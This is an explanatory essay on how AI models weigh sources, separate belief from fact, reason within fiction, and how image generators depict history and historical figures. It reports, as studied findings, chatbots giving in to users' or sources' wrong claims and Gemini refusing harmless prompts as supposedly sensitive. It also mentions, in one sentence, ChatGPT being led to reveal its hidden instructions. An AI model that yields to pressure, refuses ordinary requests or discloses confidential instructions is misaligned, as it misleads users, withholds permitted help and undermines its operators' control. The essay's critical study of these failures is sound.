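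An AI Overview summarises pages that the search engine has just found, so training wasn't the main problem here. The model has the documents in context and could consider what kind of page each one is. Google's *AI Overviews* explains that hardly anybody had asked how many rocks to eat, so there was little serious material on the question, and that a geological software company had republished the satire on its website. This made the joke appear to come from people who know about rocks instead of a site known for satire. Google responded by limiting satire, humour and forum posts in the summaries, but changing which pages the model is given doesn't make it better at reading them.

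The invented disease bixonimania is a different case, because the documents describing it said they were made up. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, and her team described it in early 2024 in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no other scientist has reviewed). In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she listed the clues: the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section states that the whole paper is invented.

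Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which relays reporting by Nature, reports that by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling the invented disease, bixonimania, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested allergies and conjunctivitis, then suggested bixonimania after ruling those out. People also missed the signs that the disease was fake, since a peer-reviewed journal article cited it as real.

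Osmanovic Thunström presents this as a lesson about training data, but the chatbots may instead have found the preprints online and read them badly. Some chatbots can search the web, and the answers appeared within months.

### The SMeL Test

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examines whether models use a source when they can see it (SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy). Every document has a web address above it. GPT-4o wrote the documents, which describe government agencies, crimes and natural disasters that don't exist, so that no model could answer from memory. It imitated seven kinds of source: the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, the fan fiction site fanfiction.net, and rambling text with no stated source.

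In one pair, the encyclopedia lists a disability institute's annual budget as $11 billion. In the fan fiction, a mother hears that the institute has her son's paperwork and recalls reading that its budget is $9.5 billion.

The models had three tasks:

- Ignoring a dubious source: the only document with the answer comes from 4chan, fan fiction or an unknown source, and the model should reply "I don't know".
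- Resolving a contradiction: a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one.
- Filtering: the model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out whatever only the unreliable one states.

Ahdritz and Kleiman mixed in irrelevant web pages and prompted the model to judge the sources' quality and discard the less trustworthy ones. The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was the *Britannica*.

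| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7, without reasoning | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| o3-mini | 98.3% | 4.2% | 26.2% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The last four are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They did best at resolving contradictions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at the other two tasks. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones from the same family. When the only source was an untrustworthy one, the lowest failure rate was Gemini's 37.3%, on 4chan. Every other model failed at least 83% of the time on each such source.

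All the models could say which sources were better when asked directly. In the contradiction task, they could also act on that judgment, at least when they had sources to compare. OpenAI's o3 nearly always preferred the *Britannica*'s figure to the story's, but when it had only the story, it repeated the story's figure almost every time. It seems to rank sources without treating any as too poor to use.

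The near-100% failure rates probably overstate the problem, though. The prompt told the model to write only the answer, so it couldn't reply "$9.5 billion, according to a short story". It also asked the model to discard "less trustworthy" sources, which is a little unclear when only one document covers the subject. As Lewis pointed out, background details in a realistic story are often true. The contradiction task is flawed because it counts "I don't know" as a failure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer fairly often.

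The summaries are a fairer test because the model could qualify a claim or leave it out. One summary went wrong even though Gemini's written reasoning had labelled a fan fiction document as creative writing, to be used only if another source backed it up. Gemini then drafted a vague sentence about grants, but its final summary named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appears only in the fan fiction. The readers in Marsh and Fazio's experiments also repeated some errors they had noticed.

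Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles. Each pair had one article from Reuters and one from a site that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable, with a conflicting detail inserted, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed on 28.8% of these pairs, compared with an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24.0%, compared with 9.3%. The researchers suggest that the real articles were harder to tell apart because both were written as news. If so, the models had been relying partly on style, even though the source was printed above the text.

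### Where newer models stand

No one seems to have published a rerun of the SMeL Test on current models. Several studies from 2026 test parts of the same skill. They suggest that models respond to a source's credibility when the prompt states it, but are much worse at inferring it.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 along with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when an apparently credible source made the claim than when the user did, and more often still when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer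 mostly chose the source's.

Real sources seldom come with a stated accuracy rate. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how far models moved towards a claim with the actual reliability of its source. The correlation was only 0.089, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When the models first rated each source themselves, the correlation with their own ratings was 0.46. So the models misjudged the sources and also made limited use of their own judgements. Bigger and newer models were better at recognising true claims, but no better at weighing sources. However, a user reported what each source had said, so a model could reasonably have doubted the report.

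Repetition can also outweigh the source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and products. They put the facts in plain tables so that style couldn't give anything away, and measured a preference for source *x* over source *y* as

P(A | A from *x*, B from *y*) − P(A | no sources),

where A and B are the two conflicting answers. If a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources and 70% when a government registry supports A and a social media user supports B, the preference is 0.2. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79.2%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

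These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may be less influenced by repetition. Repetition matters for depiction conventions because a search for Viking helmets could easily return one museum page and a dozen costume shop pages.

Models can also be too suspicious of a type of source. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) examined 85 cases in which GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2 had labelled a real entertainment story as fake. The models often doubted a claim because no public institution could confirm it, although entertainment news normally comes from interviews and celebrities' representatives. The researchers tried four new prompts on GPT-5.2. Each corrected at most three of 33 such mistakes and made the model label between three and eight other real stories as fake. Like the general warning before Butler's film clips, a rule that celebrity news is unreliable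 doesn't specify which claims are false.

### Saying what somebody believes

A model asked what Vikings wear in a film should be able to say that they wear horned helmets, without accepting this as history or answering a question about real Vikings instead. "In the film, Vikings wear horns" is like "Mary believes that Vikings wore horns" in that each sentence can be true even though the part about Vikings is false.

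Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested whether models can keep a belief separate from the facts (Nature Machine Intelligence, November 2025). An earlier version, *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), explains how they built the test. They collected 500 true sentences from ten subjects and changed each slightly to make a false one. For example, they replaced Japan with the UK in "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994". They then put each of the 1,000 sentences into 13 kinds of question, for a total of 13,000 questions.

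Some questions ask whether a sentence is true. Others state a belief and ask the model to confirm it, in the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The correct answer to these is always yes. But when a user said they believed that "octothorpe" is another name for the % symbol, GPT-4o answered no, because it's a name for the # symbol.

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the published results for 24 models. "Newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and those released after it.

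| Result | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Reduction when "I believe…" introduces a false belief | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Reduction when "Mary believes…" introduces a false belief | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The newer models had almost no trouble acknowledging Mary's false beliefs, so they can evidently separate a belief from a fact. They failed when the belief was the user's own, and often corrected the user instead of answering the question. Training chatbots to be helpful and accurate may encourage this, though the study doesn't establish the cause. The encouraging result about Mary is more relevant to fiction, because what a film shows is also a claim by someone other than the user.

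GPT-4o made a related mistake with a true belief. A user said they believed that Geoffrey Hinton had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and asked whether they believed it. The model said no. The award was too recent for it to know about, and it answered from memory even though the user had stated the belief in the question.

### Reasoning inside an invented world

Sometimes the user wants the model to set aside what it learned about the world in training. Someone who supplies the rules of an invented game or a chapter of a fantasy novel wants answers that follow from that document, even where it contradicts the real world.

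CL-bench tests this with 1,899 tasks based on 500 long documents, and a model must meet every requirement of a task to pass it. Wu, Xiao and colleagues tried to train the skill in *Learning to Learn from Context* (September 2026). They took 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, technical standards and game manuals, and had a model change the names and numbers. Without seeing the document, one model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly, but it scored almost zero once the standard had been rewritten.

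A larger "teacher" model then answered questions about each rewritten document twice, once with the document and once without. Let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of requirements that the two answers met. The researchers kept a question only if

p₊ ≥ 0.60, p₋ ≤ 0.30 and p₊ − p₋ ≥ 0.40.

An example would pass if the teacher's answers met 80% of the requirements with the document and 20% without it. If the second figure were 50%, the example would fail because the teacher could answer too much of the question from memory. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, was trained on the 9,625 remaining examples, including the teacher's reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for meeting the requirements.

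| CL-bench tasks based on | Before | After learning from the teacher | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | 9.0% | 12.2% | 14.1% |
| Fictional or unclear contexts | 17.5% | 31.1% | 32.9% |

The training documents were altered versions of real ones, yet the gain was largest on invented material. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general way of reasoning from a document. But they sorted the contexts themselves, and they note that the tasks based on public documents may just be harder. The model still failed two-thirds of the fictional tasks. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of remembered facts, fell from 20.9 to 18.7 after learning from the teacher, then rose to 20.4 after reinforcement learning.

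A model may also accept a premise without fully reasoning from it. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, told six models about an invented village where two men forecast the height of the river. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The men then gave natural or spiritual causes for local events, blaming a summer fever, for example, on goat pens or on the spirits of the burial ground. Five of the models gave more weight to the better forecaster's word when the cause was natural, but hardly any more when it was spiritual.

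That's sensible enough in the real world. But Guan then told the models that they had always lived in a village where people take spirits to exist. The models rated the spiritual explanations as considerably more likely, but four of the five still gave the better forecaster's record less weight when he blamed a spirit. Some of this gap may be reasonable even in the story, since being good at predicting rivers doesn't make someone an expert on spirits.

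### Why the two skills conflict

A factual question about the real world calls for a kind of updating that Bayes' rule describes. For a claim that a source makes,

odds after reading = odds before × P(source makes the claim if true) / P(source makes it if false).

Suppose a model gives a claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If a source always answers yes or no and is right 90% of the time, its support for the claim multiplies the odds by 9, which raises the probability to about 69%. As with the Viking pictures, a film that would show horns whether or not real Vikings wore them multiplies the odds by 1, so the model should stay at 20%. But if the user asks what the Vikings in the film wear, the model should rely on the film completely.

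The two cases involve the same document but different questions. Even if every source had a perfect label, which training with source labels aims to provide, a model would still have to work out whether the user is asking about the film or about the past.

Simply training a model to follow its context more, or less, will improve either its use of good information or its resistance to bad information at the expense of the other. Every document in Wu and colleagues' training set was one the model should follow, so the training did not teach it when to refuse. The SMeL Test rewards refusing. Shapira and colleagues' results show that a tendency to follow good claims can go with a tendency to follow bad ones. In a comparison that included both correct and incorrect suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the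 suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks better if one measures only resistance to users, but it also rejected many corrections it should have accepted.

The researchers looked for the cause inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using examples of the models giving in to users, they chose 1,000 weights out of billions and set them to zero. The models then gave in less often and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and software tools. When the researchers chose weights again, using only examples of the models following reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours rely only partly on the same weights.

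One control test suggests that accepting an invented premise may be easier to separate. The researchers replaced the labels in a sorting task with arbitrary symbols, and the models had to work out each symbol's meaning from a few examples. Removing the weights made essentially no difference to how well they did this. Learning an arbitrary rule for one task is a bit like accepting the rules of a story, though much simpler, so it might be possible to make a model harder to mislead about facts without making it worse at fiction.

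A model can also hold on to a premise for too long. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some of its models, after being told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

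## How do image generators picture the past?

A prompt such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century" leaves the image generator to supply nearly everything, including the clothes, the room, the listener's face and the medium the picture appears to be in, such as painting or photography. These details come from its training, so they show which conventions it has learned.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić examined such additions in HistVis, a set of 30,000 generated images presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Every prompt had the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]". They combined 100 activities that belong to no particular age, such as cooking dinner, praying or feeding an animal, with ten periods: the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st, and the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. Three open models, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion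 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1 Schnell, made ten images for each combination. Only the period changes between two prompts about cooking dinner, so consistent differences between the pictures come from what the model associates with the period.

### Engraved centuries and grey decades

To measure style, the researchers trained a classifier on artworks to recognise drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs. It was right about nine times out of ten. They counted photographs with hardly any colour as a sixth style, monochrome. If Pₘ(s | t) is the share of model *m*'s images of period *t* that have style *s*, the style-dominance score is

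VSD(m, t) = maxₛ Pₘ(s | t),

which is simply the share of the commonest style. SDXL made 1,000 images of the 17th century, and the classifier labelled 93% of them engravings, so the score is 0.93. If all six styles had been equally common, it would have been 0.17. The table gives the commonest style and its share for seven of the ten periods.

| Period | FLUX.1 | SD3 | SDXL | SDXL, asked for photorealism |
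|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | painting, 88% | painting, 86% | engraving, 93% | engraving, 83% |
| 19th century | painting, 58% | painting, 64% | engraving, 61% | engraving, 51% |
| 1910s | monochrome, 75% | monochrome, 82% | monochrome, 73% | painting, 78% |
| 1930s | monochrome, 77% | monochrome, 79% | monochrome, 73% | painting, 51% |
| 1950s | monochrome, 50% | monochrome, 54% | monochrome, 66% | illustration, 82% |
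| 1970s | colour photo, 91% | colour photo, 85% | colour photo, 33% | illustration, 70% |
| 21st century | colour photo, 84% | colour photo, 94% | illustration, 83% | illustration, 90% |

The pictures that survive from the 17th century are paintings, prints and drawings, because photography didn't exist yet, and most surviving photographs of the 1930s are black and white. In the notation for the mixture of sources, the share of each source type now depends on the period, so p(s) becomes p(s | t), and a generator that fits its training data will reproduce those shares. The link it learns between period and style is roughly true of the archive, and a grey picture of the 1930s may still show the coat, the stove and the haircut correctly. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić agree that the styles aren't factual errors, but they think the styles reinforce fixed ideas of how each period is supposed to look.

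The archive can't explain everything in the table. SDXL makes engravings of the 17th century where the other two models make paintings, and it renders even the 21st century as illustration 83% of the time, though photographs of it are plentiful. Some of SDXL's stylistic preference therefore has nothing to do with the past. FLUX.1 and SD3 are better evidence of the archive's influence, because they switch to colour photography for recent periods. FLUX.1 splits its images of the 1950s, when photographers were moving from monochrome to colour, almost evenly between the two.

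The researchers then tried to change SDXL's default styles through the prompt. They asked for "a photorealistic image" of each activity and added the negative prompt "black and white image", which describes what the program should avoid. Images of the 17th, 18th and 19th centuries were still mostly engravings. Monochrome was no longer the most common style for the 1910s, 1930s and 1950s, but it was replaced by paintings and illustrations rather than colour photographs. For the 1970s, colour photographs had been the most common style at 33%, but with the new prompts illustrations rose to 70%, leaving fewer colour photographs than before.

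The wording may be part of the problem. People call a painting or a computer rendering photorealistic, but hardly anyone describes a photograph that way. "A colour photograph" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't try it. Getting colour doesn't solve the whole problem, though. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite a 2023 essay by Fabian Offert, who tried to generate colour images of fascist parades in the 1930s. The results kept looking like early Kodachrome film or colourised black-and-white photographs.

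### Headphones in the 18th century

An anachronism, unlike a style, is clearly an error. HistVis includes generated images with headphones in the 18th century, a vacuum cleaner in the 19th, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s.

The researchers checked 30,000 images for such errors. For each prompt, they had GPT-4o list objects that might wrongly appear, about nine on average, and write a yes-or-no question about each. For music in the 18th century, one question was whether the person was using an audio device such as headphones. Three vision-language models answered the questions for every image, and the researchers used the majority answer, which matched the judgement of human volunteers 75% of the time.

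Two measures describe each kind of object:

frequency = images where the models found it / all images of that period by that generator

severity = images where the models found it / images for which GPT-4o had listed it

Suppose modern telephones appear in 10 of 1,000 images of the 18th century, a frequency of 1%. If GPT-4o listed telephones as a possible error for only those ten images, their severity is 1, because they appeared in every image for which they were listed.

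Modern clothing was the most frequent anachronism, but its severity was low, at about 0.03 in SD3's pictures of the 17th century, probably because GPT-4o listed clothing as a risk for nearly every prompt. Modern ironing equipment was rare overall, since few prompts involve ironing, but it had a severity of 1 in the same set. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić conclude that the models' pictures often match the activity in a prompt but not the period. Nearly every photograph of somebody ironing shows a modern iron, and adding "17th century" to the prompt wasn't enough to outweigh that. Some prompts also make the mistake more likely. Many people would probably imagine a phone if they read "A person navigating using a device".

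SD3 made the most errors. About 15% of its images of the 17th and 18th centuries contained at least one anachronism. That share rose to over 20% for the 19th century and 25% for the 1930s. FLUX.1 stayed at 12–13% in every century, and SDXL stayed below 5%.

SDXL produced the fewest anachronisms and was also the model that depicted early centuries as engravings. The style may have helped, because a model that imitates old prints may also copy the objects in them, whereas a realistic photograph of the 17th century can only draw on modern sources, such as film stills, re-enactments and pictures of people doing the same thing today. But a modern bottle is also harder to recognise in an engraving, so SDXL's errors may just have been less visible. SD3 and FLUX.1 mostly depicted the 17th century as paintings and still made more mistakes than SDXL, so an old-fashioned style prevents only some anachronisms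 at best.

These rates are probably too low. The three models' judgments matched closely on smartphones and differed mainly on clothing and backgrounds. The models would usually miss a coat made fifty years after its wearer's time, and so would most volunteers.

### Who is in the picture?

HistVis also compares the people in the images with the people who might plausibly have been there. A face classifier estimated the gender and race of each face, and GPT-4o estimated the percentages to expect for each activity and period. A group is over-represented by the amount that its share in the images exceeds GPT-4o's estimate.

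Compared with GPT-4o's estimates, FLUX.1 showed white people far too often, by an average of 58 percentage points in pictures of farming. It also showed too many men cooking, by 19 points, and too many women studying and teaching in the 17th and 18th centuries. The models differed a good deal from each other. SDXL's pictures of the 17th century showed 930 men and 70 women, while SD3's pictures of the 1950s showed 300 men and 700 women.

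The baseline is the weak part of this comparison. GPT-4o was told to consider the whole world, but the image prompts didn't name a place. One picture of a European farmer is a good answer to "a person plowing a field in the 17th century", though many pictures showing only European farmers would suggest a bias. GPT-4o also learned about the past from records that follow conventions, so when its answers differ from an image generator's pictures, either could be repeating a convention.

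The researchers checked GPT-4o against historical statistics for three of their twenty groups of activities: education, farming and work. Its estimates were off by 4.6 points on average, but by 17 points for Europe's share in the 19th century. The statistics covered gender and continent, not race, and didn't go back before the 19th century, so nobody has checked the estimates for race or for the 17th and 18th centuries. The paper's results are also inconsistent in places. Its text reports too many men in pictures of art, but its figures show women over-represented by 44 points. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić call the baseline a coarse approximation and use it only to look for large discrepancies. White people are so over-represented in the images that the finding would hold even if the baseline were quite inaccurate, but the smaller differences might not.

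### Dates, maps and demolished buildings

*TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) tested instructions more exact than a century, using 7,940 prompts about landscapes, animals, buildings, maps and artworks. The prompts include the Berlin Wall on 23 October 1983, a map of Europe in 1938, a one-month-old alpaca, and an artwork in a style popular in the West in 1732. All the buildings have since disappeared, and the prompts use dates from before and after their demolition, so a model must have learned when each one was standing to depict it correctly.

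Two trained annotators looked at images that five open models made from 500 of the prompts. They judged separately whether each image was free of visible defects, whether it contained the right subject, and whether it got the time right. No model got the time right in more than 75% of images in any category. The highest average across the five categories was 46%. Maps were the hardest category, with scores as low as 15%.

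That best average belonged to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model in the test. FLUX.1-dev made the cleanest pictures, with 87% free of visible errors, but it got the time right in only 38%. Better-looking images evidently aren't necessarily more accurate about when things existed, and they may be more misleading because they have fewer obvious faults. The ranking is less certain because the sample seems to include only about 20 images per model in each category.

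In HistVis, SDXL made images of the 17th century look like engravings, even though the prompts didn't ask for that style. Yet the models in TempViz, which include SDXL, often failed to produce the right kind of artwork when the prompt asked for the style of a particular time. Perhaps the phrase "17th century" is common in captions of old prints, so a model can connect the two directly, whereas with a year such as 1732 it first has to link the year to the right artistic period.

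TempViz leaves out people to avoid questions of stereotyping, so it doesn't test dress. Its tests of seasons and animal ages have little to do with history. The models in both studies date from 2022 to 2024, so their error rates may not apply to the generators people use now.

### Neanderthals from several periods at once

No paintings or photographs of Neanderthals from life exist, so every picture of them is a reconstruction. Archaeologists saw them as stooped brutes in about 1900, but now describe them as people who made complex tools and may have used medicinal plants. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Magnani and Clindaniel (2025) tried to work out which stage of this scholarship AI-generated images and texts resemble.

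The researchers had OpenAI's DALL-E 3 make 400 pictures of a day in the life of a Neanderthal. Half of the prompts asked for expert knowledge, and half told the system not to rewrite the prompt before drawing. GPT-3.5 wrote 200 descriptions of the same subject. For comparison, they collected the abstracts of 2,063 scholarly works published between 1923 and 2023.

They dated the results in three steps:

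1. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, turned every picture, description and abstract into a list of 512 numbers. Similar content should get similar lists.
2. For each year, the researchers calculated the average distance between the generated material and that year's abstracts.
3. They took the 20 closest years and averaged them.

The content of the texts dated to the early 1960s, and that of the pictures to the late 1980s and early 1990s. The content of DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts dated to the early 1970s. Pictures made from them dated to about 1986, slightly earlier than those made from the plain prompt, which dated to about 1987. Rewriting seems to have added old ideas.

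Even a picture that matched the latest research perfectly would be dated to about 2013, the average of the 20 years up to 2023. The 20 closest years were a quarter of all the years with abstracts, so there must have been about 80 in total. Picking 20 of those at random would probably give an average in the 1970s or early 1980s, which is not far from the date for the pictures. The date for the texts is better evidence of outdated content, though the wording of simple stories may also resemble that of older abstracts.

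The pictures are more informative than their average date, because a single picture can combine bodies drawn as they were around 1900 with houses from the Iron Age. Magnani and Clindaniel looked at the most typical pictures and found hairy, slightly stooped Neanderthals that have more in common with early 20th-century drawings than with current science. Muscular men dominate the pictures, and only the expert prompt produced a child. The Neanderthals also have baskets, ladders, thatched roofs, and even glass and metal, which nobody would make for tens of thousands of years.

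Magnani and Clindaniel suspect that old ideas persist because old texts are easier to get. Works published up to 1927 were out of copyright in the United States when they did the study, while much recent research is behind paywalls. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training data, so this remains a guess. If they're right, labelling pictures by source type wouldn't solve the problem, because a museum diorama from 1920 and one from 2020 are the same type of source. The model would need information about when each was made and what archaeologists have learned since.

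### Generated scenes in documentaries and history videos

People already use such pictures to teach history. According to Sapiens, they have illustrated popular articles about Neanderthals, and a museum has used AI to animate the Mesolithic period. In *KI in Geschichtsdokus*, published in the German media magazine Übermedien in October, Warkus (2026) criticises generated scenes in public television documentaries. He begins with an episode of ZDF's "Terra X History" about the Boston Tea Party, in which men in capes and three-cornered hats plot in a smoky, candlelit tavern in December 1773. The scene looks plausible, but Warkus argues that such scenes reflect the imagery of popular culture more than the events. He also objects to moving pictures of Red Army Faction member Silke Maier-Witt that nobody ever filmed.

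One reader replied that television did this long before AI. Producers used to film atmospheric scenes with underpaid amateur actors, and now they generate them because that's cheaper. In either case, the reader says, they assume nobody will notice a hat from 120 years later. Warkus partly agrees, since he traces the carelessness of AI images to our carelessness in earlier media.

The reply is fair about hats but less convincing about Maier-Witt. Viewers can usually recognise actors in a re-enactment, whereas generated footage of a real person can look like archive film. In *KI remythologisiert Geschichte*, Kohout (2026) similarly says that AI pictures of the past in general appear in the guise of documents. She adds that AI condenses a cliché so much that the original may eventually seem too ordinary to be true. Roland Meyer gives an extreme example in inside-it.ch's *Wie generative KI unser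 Bild der Geschichte verändert* (2026), where he describes social media clips of Karl Marx lecturing on surplus value. Marx died in 1883, twelve years before the Lumière brothers presented their film camera, so the footage would be an anachronism even if every detail of his clothing were correct.

The most popular videos of this kind imitate travel vlogs. In "Chloe vs History", a generated young woman films herself in ancient Rome, on the Titanic or at the D-Day landings. According to *KI-Zeitreise-Videos* (Wannenmacher, 2026), the channel had 403,000 YouTube subscribers by mid-September 2026, seven months after a British man, Jonathan Laramy, started it. Laramy told Fox News that history on YouTube was rather dry and needed freshening up, and that a personality always helps on social media. Larman (2026) writes in *The Past Goes Viral* that the channel's success suggests AI is changing how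 people recount the past. Priten Soundar-Shah, an American education specialist whom Wannenmacher quotes, objects that these videos are designed to stop people scrolling, which isn't the same as helping them learn.

Christiana Köhler, who heads the Institute of Egyptology at the University of Vienna, watched Chloe's trip to the Egypt of 2400 BC with the Austrian newspaper Der Standard and said she didn't know where to begin. The hieroglyphs are meaningless, and the buildings, pots, loaves and ornaments don't fit the date. Egyptian civilisation lasted 3,000 years, and Köhler compares the mistake to putting today's buildings in the 17th century. A generator could easily make this mistake if most of its training images of Egypt were captioned only "ancient Egypt", because it would have learned to mix all 3,000 years together.

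Köhler also suspects that some details come from films. Chloe buys a scarab amulet of a kind that probably never existed, which reminded Köhler of the flesh-eating scarabs in *The Mummy*. A pharaoh's crown made her think of *The Scorpion King*. Resemblance alone can't prove that either film was the source. Other errors are in the script, so a better image generator wouldn't correct them. Chloe says that the pyramid builders had health insurance, for which there is no evidence, and that their employers paid them in spring onions, when they mostly got grain, bread and beer.

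YouTube labels the video as AI-generated, but the label doesn't identify which details are wrong. Butler and colleagues gave students a similarly general warning before showing them film clips, and it didn't prevent errors. Time magazine's series "On This Day… 1776" drew heavy criticism for its largely generated pictures, even though it has a team of writers, human voice actors, and the film director Darren Aronofsky as executive producer.

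In all these cases the generator had to invent a scene, but it can also change a real one. In *The World Through AI*, Pfeiffer (2026) describes an archive photograph of a woman at a printing press in the Dondorf works in Frankfurt. When an AI system animated the photograph, the woman became a man. Pfeiffer attributes this to the fact that more men than women worked at such machines, which made a man the likelier figure. One example can't establish the cause, but here the system replaced the woman even though it was given a photograph of her.

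## How do image generators decide what a historical figure looks like?

A prompt for George Washington has a clearer right answer than one for a 17th-century farmer, because painters recorded Washington's face. A generator can still get him wrong, because it may have learned his name from pictures of actors as well as portraits, and the company that runs it may add instructions about how people should look.

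### Actors with historical names

Christopher Jackson, who is Black, played George Washington in the Broadway musical *Hamilton*, which deliberately cast actors who weren't white in most of its leading roles. In the television series *Bridgerton*, a Black actress, Golda Rosheuvel, plays Queen Charlotte, the wife of George III. Audiences understand that this kind of casting is a depiction convention, and hardly anyone leaves *Hamilton* thinking that Washington was Black.

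*Bridgerton* is set in an alternative Regency England where the queen is Black in the story as well as on the screen, while in *Hamilton* the actor's race isn't a fact about the character. Labeling both as fiction wouldn't give a model enough information to work out what is true in each story.

Publicity stills from these productions appear online labeled with the historical figures' names, and sometimes without the actors' names, as can happen with stills of O'Toole as Lawrence.

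Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how far such stills shape a generator's output. The nearest work is probably *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), which compares generated faces with training pictures of the same person. Training pictures of the actor Samuel L. Jackson show him at different ages, with and without hair and a beard. The generated pictures show a single look, a middle-aged, bald man with little or no beard. The researchers therefore compared generated faces with only the ten training pictures that resembled them most.

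The same method could measure the effect of casting. Researchers would generate pictures of Queen Charlotte, find the ten closest training pictures, and count how many were stills of Rosheuvel and how many portraits of the queen. If generators settle on one look for historical figures too, it will probably come from the most common source. Portraits of Washington must far outnumber stills from *Hamilton*, so Queen Charlotte seems more likely than Washington to be given an actor's face.

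### What went wrong with Gemini

In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew Washington as a Black man in a white wig. The musical *Hamilton* was not the cause. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) reproduces the picture, along with images of founding fathers of colour from Meta's generator Imagine. Gemini also produced Black Vikings and Asian Nazis that users had not asked for, according to *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke", and Google paused the feature (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

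Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range is clearly wrong. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts entirely because it treated them as sensitive.

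Raghavan doesn't specify whether "tuning" meant training the model further, adding text to users' prompts, or both. Either way, Google had instructed Gemini to vary the people it depicted. He doesn't mention any confusion in the training data about what Vikings or founders looked like.

OpenAI had used similar instructions too. In July 2022 it introduced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that don't specify race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. On the University of Oxford's AI ethics website, Conitzer and Leben quote a later version of the instructions, which Leben got ChatGPT to reveal in December 2023. It told the system to use every possible descent "with EQUAL probability" when rewriting a prompt for DALL-E 3, and gave six examples: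 Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White.

White people appear twice in that list, so a system that followed it literally would give each person a one-in-three chance of being white. All the signers of the Declaration of Independence were white, but the system would show five of them as all white only once in 243 (3⁵) attempts, on average. Choices were also supposed to be "grounded in reality", but the instruction's examples of this were about occupations, not history.

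Companies have a reason to intervene in what their image generators draw. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that when DALL-E 3 drew a single person for prompts such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", 90% of the people were white and 86% were male.

A bad instruction and misleading training pictures need different remedies. A company can delete an instruction from the prompt, or limit it to requests that leave race open, without retraining the model. OpenAI dropped its rule within about a month, and Conitzer and Leben noticed obvious effects on the pictures. But if a generator had learned Washington's face from *Hamilton*, deleting the instruction wouldn't help. The generator would need captions that name the actor, or a reliable portrait to work from. And removing every still of *Hamilton* from Gemini's training data would not have stopped it from varying the founders'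 race.

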